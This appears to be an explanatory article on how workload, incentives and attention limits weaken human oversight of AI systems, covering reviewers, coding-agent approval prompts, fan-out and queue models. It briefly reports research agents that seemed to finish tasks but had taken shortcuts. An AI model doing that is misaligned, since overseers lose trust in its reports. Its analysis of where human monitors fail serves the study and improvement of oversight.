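# Organisational pressure on the people who supervise AI systems

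## What a human supervisor of an AI system does, and how oversight thins

Human oversight of AI means assigning people to check what a system produces or does, and to correct or stop it when it goes wrong. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires this oversight for systems the Act classes as high-risk. In the United States, the standards institute NIST asks organisations to define and document it. Software companies build it into their products as approval prompts, stop buttons and reminders to check the output.

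A human supervisor is a person whom a law, an employer or a product assigns to monitor, review, approve, correct or stop an AI system's outputs or actions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity. Somebody has to assign the role to a particular person, train them for it and fit it into the organisation.

Researchers have doubted since at least the early 1980s that people can do this kind of supervision reliably. A broader claim about employers is that ordinary working conditions (too many systems to watch, rewards for speed, responsibility for outcomes nobody could check) make weak oversight the usual state of an organisation rather than an occasional lapse. The opposing view is that attention is scarce and that reviewing less is often a sensible way to use it.

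### Approving, monitoring and auditing

A claims reviewer at a large American health insurer is a fairly ordinary human supervisor. In *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, Knight describes an AI system that generates thousands of recommendations a day on claim denials, eligibility and data errors, each with a confidence score and a suggested action. Reviewers concentrate on the most complex cases, look over the rest for irregularities and approve the batch. The software records the reviewer's name and a timestamp. Knight wrote this for a health-care vendor with an interest in the problem, so the account illustrates the job but doesn't show how common this version of it is.

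Some engineers supervise coding agents, which are AI systems that use tools to run commands, edit files and call other software. Until August 2026, Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, used oversight by approval as its default, meaning that the engineer had to approve each action before it ran.

The engineer can also monitor the agent as it works and interrupt when something looks wrong. This depends on noticing the problem in time. Or the engineer can audit the work by reading logs and results once it is finished. An audit comes too late to prevent the first harm, though it may allow someone to reverse it or to change the system. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) follows a computational biology laboratory that audits agents in this way. Some agents seemed to have completed a scientific task, but closer review showed that they had taken a shortcut or used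 misaligned data. The paper also describes steering, in which the user sets an agent's permissions and constraints before it starts.

People shift between these modes as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Yet the more experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of the agent's work), against 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic reads this as a change of strategy, from approving every action to stepping in when needed. That seems plausible, but the interruption rate doesn't measure how many errors users caught. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and in another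 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

### Formal and effective oversight

Formal oversight exists on paper, as a named person, a review step and a recorded approval. Oversight is effective when the person can detect a serious error and change the outcome, and usually does. The claims reviewer's batch has formal oversight whether or not the reviewer examined the claims before approving them. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, makes nearly the same distinction between "ceremonial" and substantive review.

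*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) starts from the idea that oversight exists to reduce risk, and derives four conditions for a supervisor to be effective. Any of them can fail while the review step remains in place. Most of the cases below come from *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a survey by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's own privacy watchdog. Some of these cases involve simpler automation than AI.

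The supervisor must have causal power, the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. A disconnected stop button gives them only what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. Managers can also undermine causal power. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Client advisers had the authority to override it, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

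Epistemic access means understanding the situation well enough to recognise a risk and know what would avert it. The Polish advisers also had too little of this, because they had heavy workloads and little training, and the system presented its outputs in a form that made it hard to judge whether they fitted the person being advised.

Sterz and colleagues define self-control as the ability to choose a course of action and follow it through, which includes keeping one's attention on the task. In their example, a person overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles lacks self-control if the job is so dull that a normal person's mind would inevitably wander. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was watching a television show on a phone.

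The last condition is fitting intentions, meaning that the supervisor has to want to reduce the risk. In Robodebt, an Australian scheme that recovered supposed welfare overpayments between 2016 and 2019, staff were formally responsible for validating automated debt notices. Performance targets favoured the number of notices over their accuracy, and many employees processed them without proper review. The EDPS classes this as a failure of intentions, reasoning that staff had the power and the understanding to override. It could equally be classed as a failure of epistemic access, since reviewers whose targets leave no time to look at a file don't know what is in it. The conditions overlap in practice, and Sterz and colleagues list time pressure as a threat to both causal power and epistemic access.

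They also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough in a given setting. They take moral responsibility to require all of the first three conditions. On their account, a supervisor who does not meet all three is not morally responsible for a risk they failed to stop, even if their employer's job description says otherwise.

### Four measures, and why the override rate misleads

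Thinning oversight is a fall in effective oversight while formal oversight stays in place. The paperwork looks the same before and after, so anyone who wants to see thinning has to measure the work itself. Four measures are in common use:

- time per item, the minutes or seconds a supervisor spends on each output;
- the share of items that anyone reviews at all;
- the override rate, the share of AI outputs that the supervisor changes or rejects;
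- the detection rate, the share of the AI's actual errors that the supervisor catches.

The detection rate comes closest to what matters, and it is the hardest to get, because somebody has to know which outputs were wrong. The override rate falls out of the software's logs for free. It is also easy to misread. Take two invented workplaces, each with 1,000 reviewed outputs:

| | Good system, careful reviewer | Poor system, inattentive reviewer |
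|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 20 | 100 |
| Errors caught | 18 | 18 |
| Correct outputs rejected by mistake | 2 | 2 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Detection rate | 90% | 18% |
| Errors that get through | 2 | 82 |

A manager who sees only the 2% override rate cannot tell these cases apart. If *e* is the system's error rate, *d* the share of errors the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of correct outputs the reviewer wrongly rejects, the override rate is *ed* + (1 − *e*)*f*, so different combinations of *e*, *d* and *f* can produce the same rate.

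An independent estimate of the error rate helps a good deal because it limits how high the detection rate can be. Caught errors cannot outnumber overrides, so the detection rate is at most the override rate divided by the error rate. For the poor system above, that is 2% ÷ 10%, or 20%, which is enough to show that something is wrong. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI models that write, defend and test software, applies this reasoning to the extreme case, where an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing. It recommends planting known faults in the queue and tracking how many the reviewer catches.

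A high override rate is weak evidence of good oversight. A supervisor who rejects one output in ten at random catches only about 10% of the errors. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns against reading a high correction rate as good oversight, and recommends qualitative review of cases alongside the statistics. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory, which measures a person's ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones separately from their general tendency to reject outputs.

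Real figures for both rates on the same product are rare, but Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supplies some. Users approve 97% of the prompts that ask permission for a single action and reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. The 97% is ambiguous because most of those commands were probably harmless. So Anthropic commissioned a test with 1,053 paid testers, in which one prompt partway through each session showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time. They blocked about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts.

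The testers were not working on their own code, and people may be more careful with their own files. Anthropic also published the result as part of its case for replacing most of these prompts with an automated check. Even allowing for both caveats, 13.6% is far from effective oversight, and it could not have been inferred from the approval rate.

### Automation bias, vigilance and Bainbridge's argument

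Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation instead of checking it oneself. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy dropped significantly when the suggestion was wrong, and experienced radiologists were affected too. Sterz and colleagues note that it is rational to turn one's attention to other tasks when a system works reliably. If doing so has no bad consequences for some time, the habit can become what the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey called learned carelessness.

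Declining vigilance is a separate problem that affects even people who fully intend to check. Laboratory work by Mackworth, published in 1950, and later studies found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Requiring a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An engineer who answers permission prompts all afternoon is busier than Mackworth's watchers, but the event they need to catch is just as rare. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) calls the result approval fatigue and proposes changes to both software and jobs to counter it.

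*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic paper on the wider difficulty. It discusses process plants, with examples from flight decks. Bainbridge argued that designers tend to regard human operators as unreliable and so automate whatever they can. This leaves operators with the tasks that designers could not work out how to automate, which are essentially watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

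Automation leaves operators less able to take over when they are needed. Manual skill decays without use, so a formerly expert operator who has spent years monitoring may now be an inexperienced one. Operators also lose their knowledge of the process, because people retain it by using it and seeing the results. When they take over, they lack a current picture of the plant. Manual operators used to come into the control room up to half an hour early to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator called in by an alarm has no time to do this. Takeovers usually happen when something is already wrong, so they require more skill than average.

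A further problem with monitoring is that the company installed the machine because it does the job better than the operator, but asks the operator to check its work. If the computer weighs more factors, faster, than a person can, the person cannot follow its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", and the job "very boring but very responsible". She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

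The argument about skill applies fairly directly to AI, because a reviewer who no longer assesses claims from scratch will get worse at assessing them. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. The argument about monitoring applies less completely, because a claims reviewer can in principle stop and read the file, and some outputs are much easier to check than to produce. For those tasks, the obstacle is how much time the employer allows for checking.

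### The claim in four premises

The claim about organisations can be set out as an argument:

1. Human attention is limited.
2. The volume of AI output grows, and organisations reward people for getting through it.
3. Organisations assign responsibility for the output without regard to whether the person has the capacity to check it.
4. Weaker checking rarely brings quick, visible harm.

Therefore thinning is the normal state of oversight in an organisation that uses AI.

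A reviewer with seven working hours can spend seven minutes on each of 60 claims, but only 42 seconds on each of 600. The employer could hire nine more reviewers, let the queue grow or slow the AI down, but these options look expensive for the reason given in the second premise. Because of the third, the reviewer's duty on paper stays the same as the time per claim falls. Because of the fourth, nothing happens in the short term to change anyone's mind.

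Recent papers defend parts of this argument. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that review becomes nominal once the volume of material persistently exceeds review capacity, given that capacity grows slowly and submitters can easily produce more. On the third premise, Passi and Singh find that current approaches treat users as the safety mechanism without giving them the authority or resources to supervise. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, support the fourth premise, arguing that repeated satisfactory use makes people rely more on a system and that severe failures may be too rare to correct that reliance. They offer this as a perspective and do not estimate how often it happens. The conclusion's claim about what is "normal" requires such an estimate, so logic alone cannot settle the argument.

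Reviewing less does not always make review less effective. Suppose a screening tool picks out 60 of the 600 claims, and those 60 contain 80% of the errors. A reviewer who spends seven minutes on each of the 60 and catches nine in ten of their errors will find 72% of all the errors, though nobody will look at the other 540 claims or the errors in them. If a 42-second glance at every claim catches 30% of the errors, the selective reviewer does far better while reading a tenth as many claims. Anthropic makes a related point about agents, that effective oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters, which need not involve approving every action. A drop in the share of items reviewed, or in the time spent on each, therefore counts as thinning only if the supervisor also becomes less able to catch and correct serious errors.

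Both views differ from the usual first explanation for a failure, which is that the reviewer was careless. If that were the cause, a more conscientious person in the same job would fix the problem. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) reports a case that fits this explanation badly. Debby Day, a doctor who reviewed cases for the health insurer Cigna, was catching errors in files that nurses had prepared, such as the wrong name, body part or disease. No AI was involved. In one file, a nurse had listed the mother as the patient when her newborn needed an epilepsy evaluation. By Day's account, her bosses did not want to hear about the mistakes, put her on a performance improvement plan and told her to work faster.

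Individual differences do matter. Sterz and colleagues count expertise, conscientiousness and exhaustion among the factors that help or hinder a supervisor, and the Uber driver chose to watch the show. But the US investigators of that crash also faulted the company, whose system relied on a driver's attention but did too little to ensure it.

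## Divided attention: how many AI systems one person can supervise

Uber's safety driver had one car to watch, but many people who supervise AI at work have several agents running at once, or a queue of outputs that refills as fast as they can read it, so they have to divide their attention. This is becoming more common. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) cites a McKinsey survey in which 40% of respondents said in 2026 that their organisations were scaling up agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier.

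Management writers argued about how many subordinates one person can supervise long before AI agents existed, and robotics researchers later derived a formula for how many machines one person can supervise. Nobody has found a number that holds for every job, but the factors it depends on are fairly clear.

### Span of control

A manager's span of control is the number of people who report directly to them. In 1933 the management consultant V. A. Graicunas gave an argument for keeping it small. He pointed out that a manager has to deal with relationships as well as individuals, and he counted them. With n subordinates, there are:

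- n direct relationships, between the manager and one subordinate;
- n(n − 1) cross relationships, between one subordinate and another, counting each pair from both sides;
- n(2^(n−1) − 1) group relationships, in which the manager deals with one subordinate in the company of some combination of the others.

For n subordinates, the relationships add up to n(2^(n−1) + n − 1). Five subordinates give 100 relationships and six give 222, so the sixth person more than doubles the total. Lyndall Urwick, a British consultant who helped to publicise the calculation, used it to support the rule that nobody should directly supervise more than five or six people whose work interlocks.

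Herbert Simon objected in 1946 that rules like this were proverbs, because each had an equally plausible opposite. If each manager supervises only a few people, the organisation needs more layers of management, and decisions take longer to travel through them. The rule provides no way to find the right balance. Other writers let the number vary with the type of work. In 1951 Ralph Davis thought three to eight subordinates suitable for senior managers, and up to 30 for supervisors on a shop floor.

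Graicunas was also counting relationships that could exist, most of which would never need a manager's attention. For AI, a lot depends on whether the work interlocks, which was Urwick's qualification. A reviewer's 600 insurance claims are almost unrelated, so the work of reviewing them grows in proportion to their number. Six coding agents that edit the same program are closer to what Graicunas had in mind, since a change by one can break the work of another. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, concentrates on failures of this sort, which arise when two or more agents interact.

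Simon's trade-off also applies to supervising AI agents. An employer can put an AI reviewer between the person and the agents, which gives the person less to check but adds a layer that makes its own mistakes. The analogy is weakest for the subordinates themselves, because an AI agent cannot take responsibility for its work. A manager can stop thinking about a piece of work once a trusted human subordinate has taken responsibility for it, but the supervisor of an AI agent keeps all the responsibility however well the agent performs.

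### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of machines one person can supervise at once without leaving them idle or unwatched. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, calculate it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can run before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to bring it back up. The formula is:

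fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

If a coding agent runs alone for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of an engineer's time, the engineer can deal with five others while it runs, so the fan-out is 6. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, reach the same result from the share of the person's time each robot takes up. The agent needs 4 minutes in every 24, or one sixth of the engineer's time, so six agents fill it.

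Now suppose that 4 minutes is enough to skim the agent's work and give it a new instruction, but that checking the work properly takes 10. The fan-out falls to 3. The formula can also be used to calculate the time available for each check from the number of agents. An employer who gives an engineer six of these agents has in effect limited each check to 4 minutes, regardless of the company's review policy. With eleven agents, the limit is 2 minutes.

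Crandall and colleagues present the formula as an upper bound for identical robots that work independently. When the robots differ, each one's neglect time must be long enough for the operator to deal with all the others. Suppose an engineer has two of the 20-minute agents, at 4 minutes per interaction, and a third agent that needs a one-minute decision after every 5 minutes of work. The three would fill only about half of the engineer's time. But if the first two need attention at the same time, they take 8 minutes, and the third agent runs past its 5-minute limit.

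Experiments with simulated robots have produced a range of figures for how many one person can supervise. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood aimed to validate a version of the formula. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that their users, who directed robots in a search task, gained little from adding more than about eight. Olsen and Wood expected this plateau to depend heavily on the task.

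Fan-out was designed to measure how many machines a person can keep productive, so none of these figures is the number of AI agents a person can check. They also depend on the threshold somebody chooses for "acceptable performance". Crandall and colleagues note that a lower threshold allows a longer neglect time, so an organisation can raise its fan-out by accepting worse work.

The neglect time can also be wrong. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that is approaching its target fast but driving into a dead end, so its measured performance is excellent until it has to turn back. Similarly, a coding agent that has misunderstood its instructions keeps producing code at full speed, and nothing on the screen shows that the engineer should step in. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) addresses part of this problem by distinguishing how long a robot can manage alone from how long its operator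 thinks it can. In a test of the new model, the two most common older models both overestimated fan-out, and the larger the gap between the operator's estimate and the robot's ability, the further actual fan-out fell below the theoretical figure.

Interaction time is probably longer for AI agents than it first appears. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that an agent can produce the right output for the wrong reasons, so its user needs to review how it worked as well as what it delivered. Mitchell and colleagues describe the records needed for this review as dense, long, quickly generated and scattered across components that can change or disappear. They say that a simple question, such as why the agent chose a particular tool, can be effectively impossible to answer.

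### Agents that wait for their supervisor

An engineer with six agents and a fan-out of 6 is busy every minute, and can keep up only if the agents need attention in perfect rotation. In practice, two will sometimes need it at once, and one will have to wait.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added this waiting to the formula:

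fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If the 20-minute agent waits an average of 4 minutes before the engineer turns to it, the fan-out drops from 6 to 3.5. If each check takes 10 minutes, the same wait lowers the fan-out from 3 to about 2.4.

To measure the waits, Cummings and Mitchell asked 12 people, most of them with military or flying experience, to supervise four simulated drones attacking air defences. Each person did two 30-minute sessions, one with seven unexpected events that required a new plan and one with 13. They each used one of four versions of the planning software. The simplest was a table of text. The most automated version armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

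On average, a drone waited 35 seconds in a queue while the operator was busy with another drone, about 82 seconds while the operator worked on its problem, and 264 seconds because the operator had not noticed that it needed attention. The researchers counted this last kind of wait only when the operator was not doing any other task. The main cause of delay was therefore that operators lost track of the drones, and having too much to do at that moment mattered less.

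Including the waits cut the estimated capacity in the busier session by 36% for the most automated version of the software and by up to 67% for the others. Only three people used each version, so the differences between versions are uncertain, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against applying specific results to other kinds of work. Unnoticed problems caused most of the waiting, 63% in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one. This finding seems more likely to hold for AI agents, since an agent that has gone wrong often gives no alarm.

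### How a queue builds up

The simplest mathematical model of a queue shows how quickly waiting grows when a supervisor is nearly always busy. One person reviews items in the order they come. Items arrive at random, and the length of a review varies randomly around an average, s. Utilisation is the share of the person's working time that reviews take up. The average time between an item's arrival and the end of its review is then:

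time in system = s ÷ (1 − utilisation)

With reviews that average 5 minutes, this gives:

| Utilisation | Average time from arrival to end of review |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10 minutes |
| 70% | about 17 minutes |
| 90% | 50 minutes |
| 95% | 100 minutes |

Raising a reviewer's utilisation from 70% to 95% adds about a third to their workload but makes everyone wait six times as long. A manager who sees a reviewer at 70% may therefore overestimate how much more work they can take on without long delays.

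Suppose instead that volume doubles from the 70% level and the employer hires nobody. About 17 items now arrive every hour, but a person who spends 5 minutes on each can finish only 12. The backlog grows by nearly five items an hour and reaches about 34 by the end of a seven-hour day. To keep the average at 17 minutes, the reviewer has to cut each review to about 2.9 minutes, and will still be busier than before, at 82% utilisation.

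Reid and colleagues list oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures that concern them. Saturation begins when the AI systems produce more work than their supervisor can do at the intended depth. If the supervisor keeps spending 5 minutes on each item, a backlog makes the problem obvious. Saturation can be hard to see from outside if the supervisor speeds up instead, because the company's records might then show the same 17-minute turnaround as last year and twice as many approvals.

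The model is crude, and an employer has other options. A second reviewer sharing the same queue would bring the average below 10 minutes, even if the volume doubled and each review still took the full 5 minutes. The employer could also let the queue grow. A long queue doesn't make reviewers check less carefully if nobody minds when the results arrive, so the pressure to shorten reviews depends on how the organisation rewards speed.

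In another respect the model is too optimistic, because it assumes that a person who is busy 95% of the time reviews as well as one who is busy 70% of the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse above 70% utilisation. Those operators were controlling vehicles, so the threshold may be different for people reading code or insurance claims. As a rough guide, though, a 70% limit would let the engineer supervise at most four of the 20-minute agents if each check takes 4 minutes, or two if each takes 10.

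### Vigilance, rare errors and competing tasks

Even a supervisor with plenty of time can miss things. Mackworth began his vigilance research in 1943 to find out why radar operators in British aircraft were failing to spot German submarines. In his laboratory test, described in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025), people watched a clock hand that moved in regular steps and reported the occasional double jump. Their detection rate fell fastest in the first half-hour of a two-hour watch.

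Mackworth also tried to prevent the decline. *The vigilance decrement*, a history of the field by Klein and Feltmate (2025), reports that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, but a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on their performance reduced or eliminated the decline. In a later experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced it.

Researchers still disagree about what declines. People may get worse at telling a signal from a non-signal (a loss of sensitivity), or they may become less willing to report a doubtful one. They may also stop looking for a while, which is hard to distinguish from the other two in the data. Klein and Feltmate describe more than ten early studies that found no loss of sensitivity and several that found one. The distinction matters for AI review because a reviewer who notices a problem and lets it pass needs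 a different kind of help from one who no longer notices.

Mackworth's test is a good match for the work of an engineer who watches one agent's log scroll by, but a worse match for that of a busy reviewer. Hemmerich and colleagues distinguish vigilance, which is like driving down an empty highway, from the more intense attention needed in city traffic. Someone who works through a stack of claims or switches between six agents needs the more intense kind.

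Experiments on visual search are closer to that situation, because the person has to examine every item. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent objects, similar to an X-ray of a suitcase. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. When tools were rare, they also took much less time to decide that an image contained no tool.

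The effect may be even stronger for very rare items. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on psychologist Stephen Mitroff's study of a baggage-screening game. Players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Researchers disagree about how hard this problem is to fix. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people respond too quickly when targets are rare, and that many of the misses disappear if they can go back and correct their last answer. If this holds for review tools, an undo button could prevent many misses. But *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven other changes that Wolfe and his collaborators tried, including slower responses and pairs of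 searchers. The only one that helped was inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback, which also produced more false alarms.

People who supervise several AI systems must also divide their attention among those systems and the rest of their job. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that people become complacent about automation when manual tasks compete with the automated task for their attention. An engineer who writes code while three agents run in the background works under these conditions.

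Most of this research used radar displays, suitcases and flight simulators. The closest equivalent with AI outputs is Anthropic's test of permission prompts, in which testers caught fewer of the dangerous commands later in a session, as the older experiments would predict. But testers who had seen more prompts had also worked for longer and seen more harmless commands, so the test cannot separate the effects of declining vigilance, the rarity of dangerous commands and habit.

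Users interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) adjusted how closely they checked an AI system's work to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the system. Under time pressure, they put finishing the task ahead of understanding how the AI had produced the output. Much of this was deliberate, and some of it was probably sensible, but people could also stop checking without noticing. One participant realised this had happened only after the AI cited an article that did not exist, which "snapped me out of it". Another connected their lapses with being tired and slouching. Interviews cannot show how often this happens, but they suggest that asking supervisors whether they still check carefully is a poor way to find out.

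### Expert reviewers in New Zealand

*'Like drinking from a firehose'*, a 2026 comment piece by the New Zealand-based researchers Tate and Yang, describes what saturation looks like in offices where people write reports and proposals. It draws on an industry panel for business students and on conversations with organisations. It gives no sample size or method, so it is evidence that the problem exists in some workplaces, but not of how widespread it is.

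Tate and Yang divide office workers into creators, who use AI to generate documents, often on subjects they don't know well, and reviewers, who are the subject experts. A creator can now generate a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, and the reviewer then spends hours reading, correcting and rewriting it. They estimate that the reviewer's share of the work on an advanced draft has risen from about 20% to more than 80%.

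The fourfold increase in these percentages doesn't necessarily mean more time spent reviewing. Suppose a report once took the creator eight hours and the reviewer two. If AI cuts the creator's part to half an hour and the reviewer still spends two hours, the reviewer's share rises from 20% to 80%. The reviewer's load grows for other reasons. The draft may need more repair, and the creator now has seven and a half hours left to generate more reports. A creator who spent the whole day this way would produce 16 reports, which would take 32 hours to review.

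Reviewers sometimes cope by letting problems pass. Tate and Yang also report burnout, low job satisfaction and high turnover among subject experts in the organisations they spoke with. They add that experts who resign may be replaced by junior colleagues who trust AI-generated content more and sign it off faster, but this is a prediction and they don't describe a case of it. If that happened, the usual measures would improve, with a shorter queue and a lower override rate, even though the company had lost the people best able to find errors.

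### Would better AI raise the limit?

These limits will clearly shift to some extent as AI improves. If the 20-minute agent could run for an hour and still needed only 10 minutes of checking, the engineer's fan-out would rise from 3 to 7. Reid and colleagues describe agents' abilities as growing rapidly since late 2024, especially in software. Interface design matters too. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* cites work by Squire, Trafton and Parasuraman in which it had a large effect on how many robots a person could control.

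However, neglect time and interaction time are not independent. An agent that works for an hour usually produces more work to check than one that works for 20 minutes. If an hour's work takes 30 minutes to check, the fan-out is 3 again. Olsen and Goodrich made a similar point about a robot that accepts instructions in formal logic. It might run alone for a long time, but writing the instructions would take so much effort that the operator ended up worse off. They also argued that the effort per robot rises with the number of robots, because the operator has to remember what each one is doing.

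One person can supervise more AI systems when checking their output takes less effort relative to the work itself, and this varies a lot between jobs. Software is easier to check because automated tests can verify much of the output and errors surface quickly. Reid and colleagues contrast it with law, where a qualified practitioner has to judge the output. An engineer whose agents return work that has passed a reliable set of tests may be able to supervise many of them, but a lawyer whose agents return 40-page memos probably can't, even if the memos are very good.

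Agents that can do more on their own can also take up more of a person's attention. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* models several agents that share one person, who can answer at most one question per period. When an agent has more work it can do without further information, it can end up asking its questions sooner, because it can keep working while it waits for an answer. Asking sooner saves the agent time but increases the demand on the person, who may end up answering questions the agent could have resolved itself.

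Tools meant to help the supervisor also need testing. One version of Cummings and Mitchell's software predicted busy periods and recommended schedule changes. Participants who used it became so absorbed in fixing predicted problems that they lost track of the drones. More recently, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface for checking a computer-using agent's work after the fact. The interface strongly affected participants' confidence, but that doesn't show whether they caught more errors. The participants all worked for one large technology firm, and the interface was a mock-up without the automated annotations a real product would need. According to the paper, a fully automated version might make mistakes of its own.

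As AI errors become rarer, people get worse at finding them, which can reduce the benefit of a more reliable system. Suppose a reviewer missed AI errors at the same rates as players missed illegal items in the baggage game. At an error rate of 1%, about 8 errors in every 10,000 outputs would get through. At 0.15%, about 11 would, so the final result would be slightly worse even though the AI had become nearly seven times as reliable. With the miss rates from Wolfe and colleagues, the final result improves as errors become rarer, with 350 errors per 10,000 getting through when half the items contain one and only 30 when 1% do. Both calculations use miss rates from visual search, and players of the game had to look for dozens of kinds of item at once, so the rates for reviewing AI outputs may differ. Still, the calculations show that a supervisor can easily become less effective as an AI system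 becomes safer, and that an employer who wants to know the combined result has to measure it.

The time that better tools save improves oversight only if supervisors get to keep it. A senior manager at a multinational told Tate and Yang that the company aimed to cut its engineering team to a quarter of its size within 18 months. If the amount of work to check stayed the same, each remaining engineer would have four times as much to check, and better tools would have to cut the time per check by three quarters just to keep workloads where they are now.

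## Throughput incentives: what reviewers are rewarded for

An employer's reward system determines whether its supervisors keep the time that better tools save. Closed cases are much easier to count than caught errors, so employers tend to reward speed and only ask for accuracy. Economists and management researchers described the likely result decades ago, and there have since been two well-documented examples at American health insurers.

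### Measured and unmeasured work

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, modelled a worker who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Applied to a reviewer, the model has two kinds of effort: *a*, the effort that goes into closing cases, and *b*, the effort that goes into checking them. The employer sees only the number of cases closed, *x*, which depends on *a* and on luck, and pays:

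pay = fixed wage + *s* × *x*

Here *s* is the reward for each closed case. The reward can be money, a place on a dashboard, or avoiding dismissal.

Suppose that an hour of closing cases is as tiring as an hour of checking. If *s* is above zero, only closing cases earns the reviewer extra pay, so a reviewer who cares only about pay and tiredness will stop checking, however small *s* is. If *s* is zero, the reviewer has no reason to prefer either task and may as well divide the day as the employer asks. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do some work without a bonus, and conclude that a flat wage can be the best contract even when the employer has a good, objective measure of output.

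Usually the two tasks compete only partly. If the employer can ignore the effects of luck, the best reward is then:

*s* = *B*ₐ − *k* × *B*_b

*B*ₐ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on closing cases, *B*_b is the value of the same amount of effort on checking, and *k* is how much checking the reviewer gives up for each extra unit of closing. If closing one more case is worth £4 and displaces checking worth £3, a reward of £1 makes sense. If closing that case displaces checking worth £6, the best reward is negative, so the employer should not reward speed. When badly checked cases come back to the same reviewer, careful work saves time later, so *k* may be negative and a reward for speed may improve checking.

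Steven Kerr made a less mathematical version of the argument in 1975. The updated version, *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), argues that people find out what their organisation rewards and then do it, or pretend to, often neglecting everything else. One of his examples is an insurer that wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately. It counted complaints, but patients complain about underpayment far more than overpayment. It also expected staff to pay claims within two days, a deadline they would miss if they wrote to a doctor for clarification. New employees soon learned the informal rule "When in doubt, pay it out!"

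The model's reviewer is a caricature, because many people want to get decisions right whatever the dashboard rewards. But they pay for it. Debby Day, the Cigna doctor whose bosses told her to work faster, had a score on a monthly dashboard that she and more than 70 colleagues could see. Cigna would not explain the score, so Rucker and Armstrong worked out a formula that reproduced it for 87% of the doctors:

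score = (cases handled × minutes allotted per case) ÷ minutes worked

In early 2022, doctors were allotted four minutes for a prior authorisation (a decision, made before treatment, on whether the insurer will pay for it). On this formula, a doctor who spent every working minute on such cases and averaged four minutes would score 100%, and one who averaged ten would score 40%. In 2020, Cigna had required Day to score at least 70%, which with a four-minute allotment would allow an average of about 5.7 minutes per case. The formula did not measure whether the decisions were right. Day asked how often appeals overturned the doctors' decisions, but by her account nobody would tell her.

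Cigna disputes much of this. It says the allotments were average times, that it used the dashboard mainly to plan staffing, and that its doctors' pay did not depend on how long they spent on each case. But Day's boss had told her in a 2019 email that transaction volume was a factor in raises, bonuses and stock awards.

### What a careful check is worth

A slower review can cost more than it saves, so none of this shows that four minutes is too short. Suppose 2% of the AI's outputs in an invented queue contain an error. A careful check takes 10 minutes and catches 80% of errors, while a quick approval takes 2 minutes and catches 20%. The careful check catches another 60% of the errors, or 1.2 per 100 items, and its extra 8 minutes cost £6 per item at £45 an hour.

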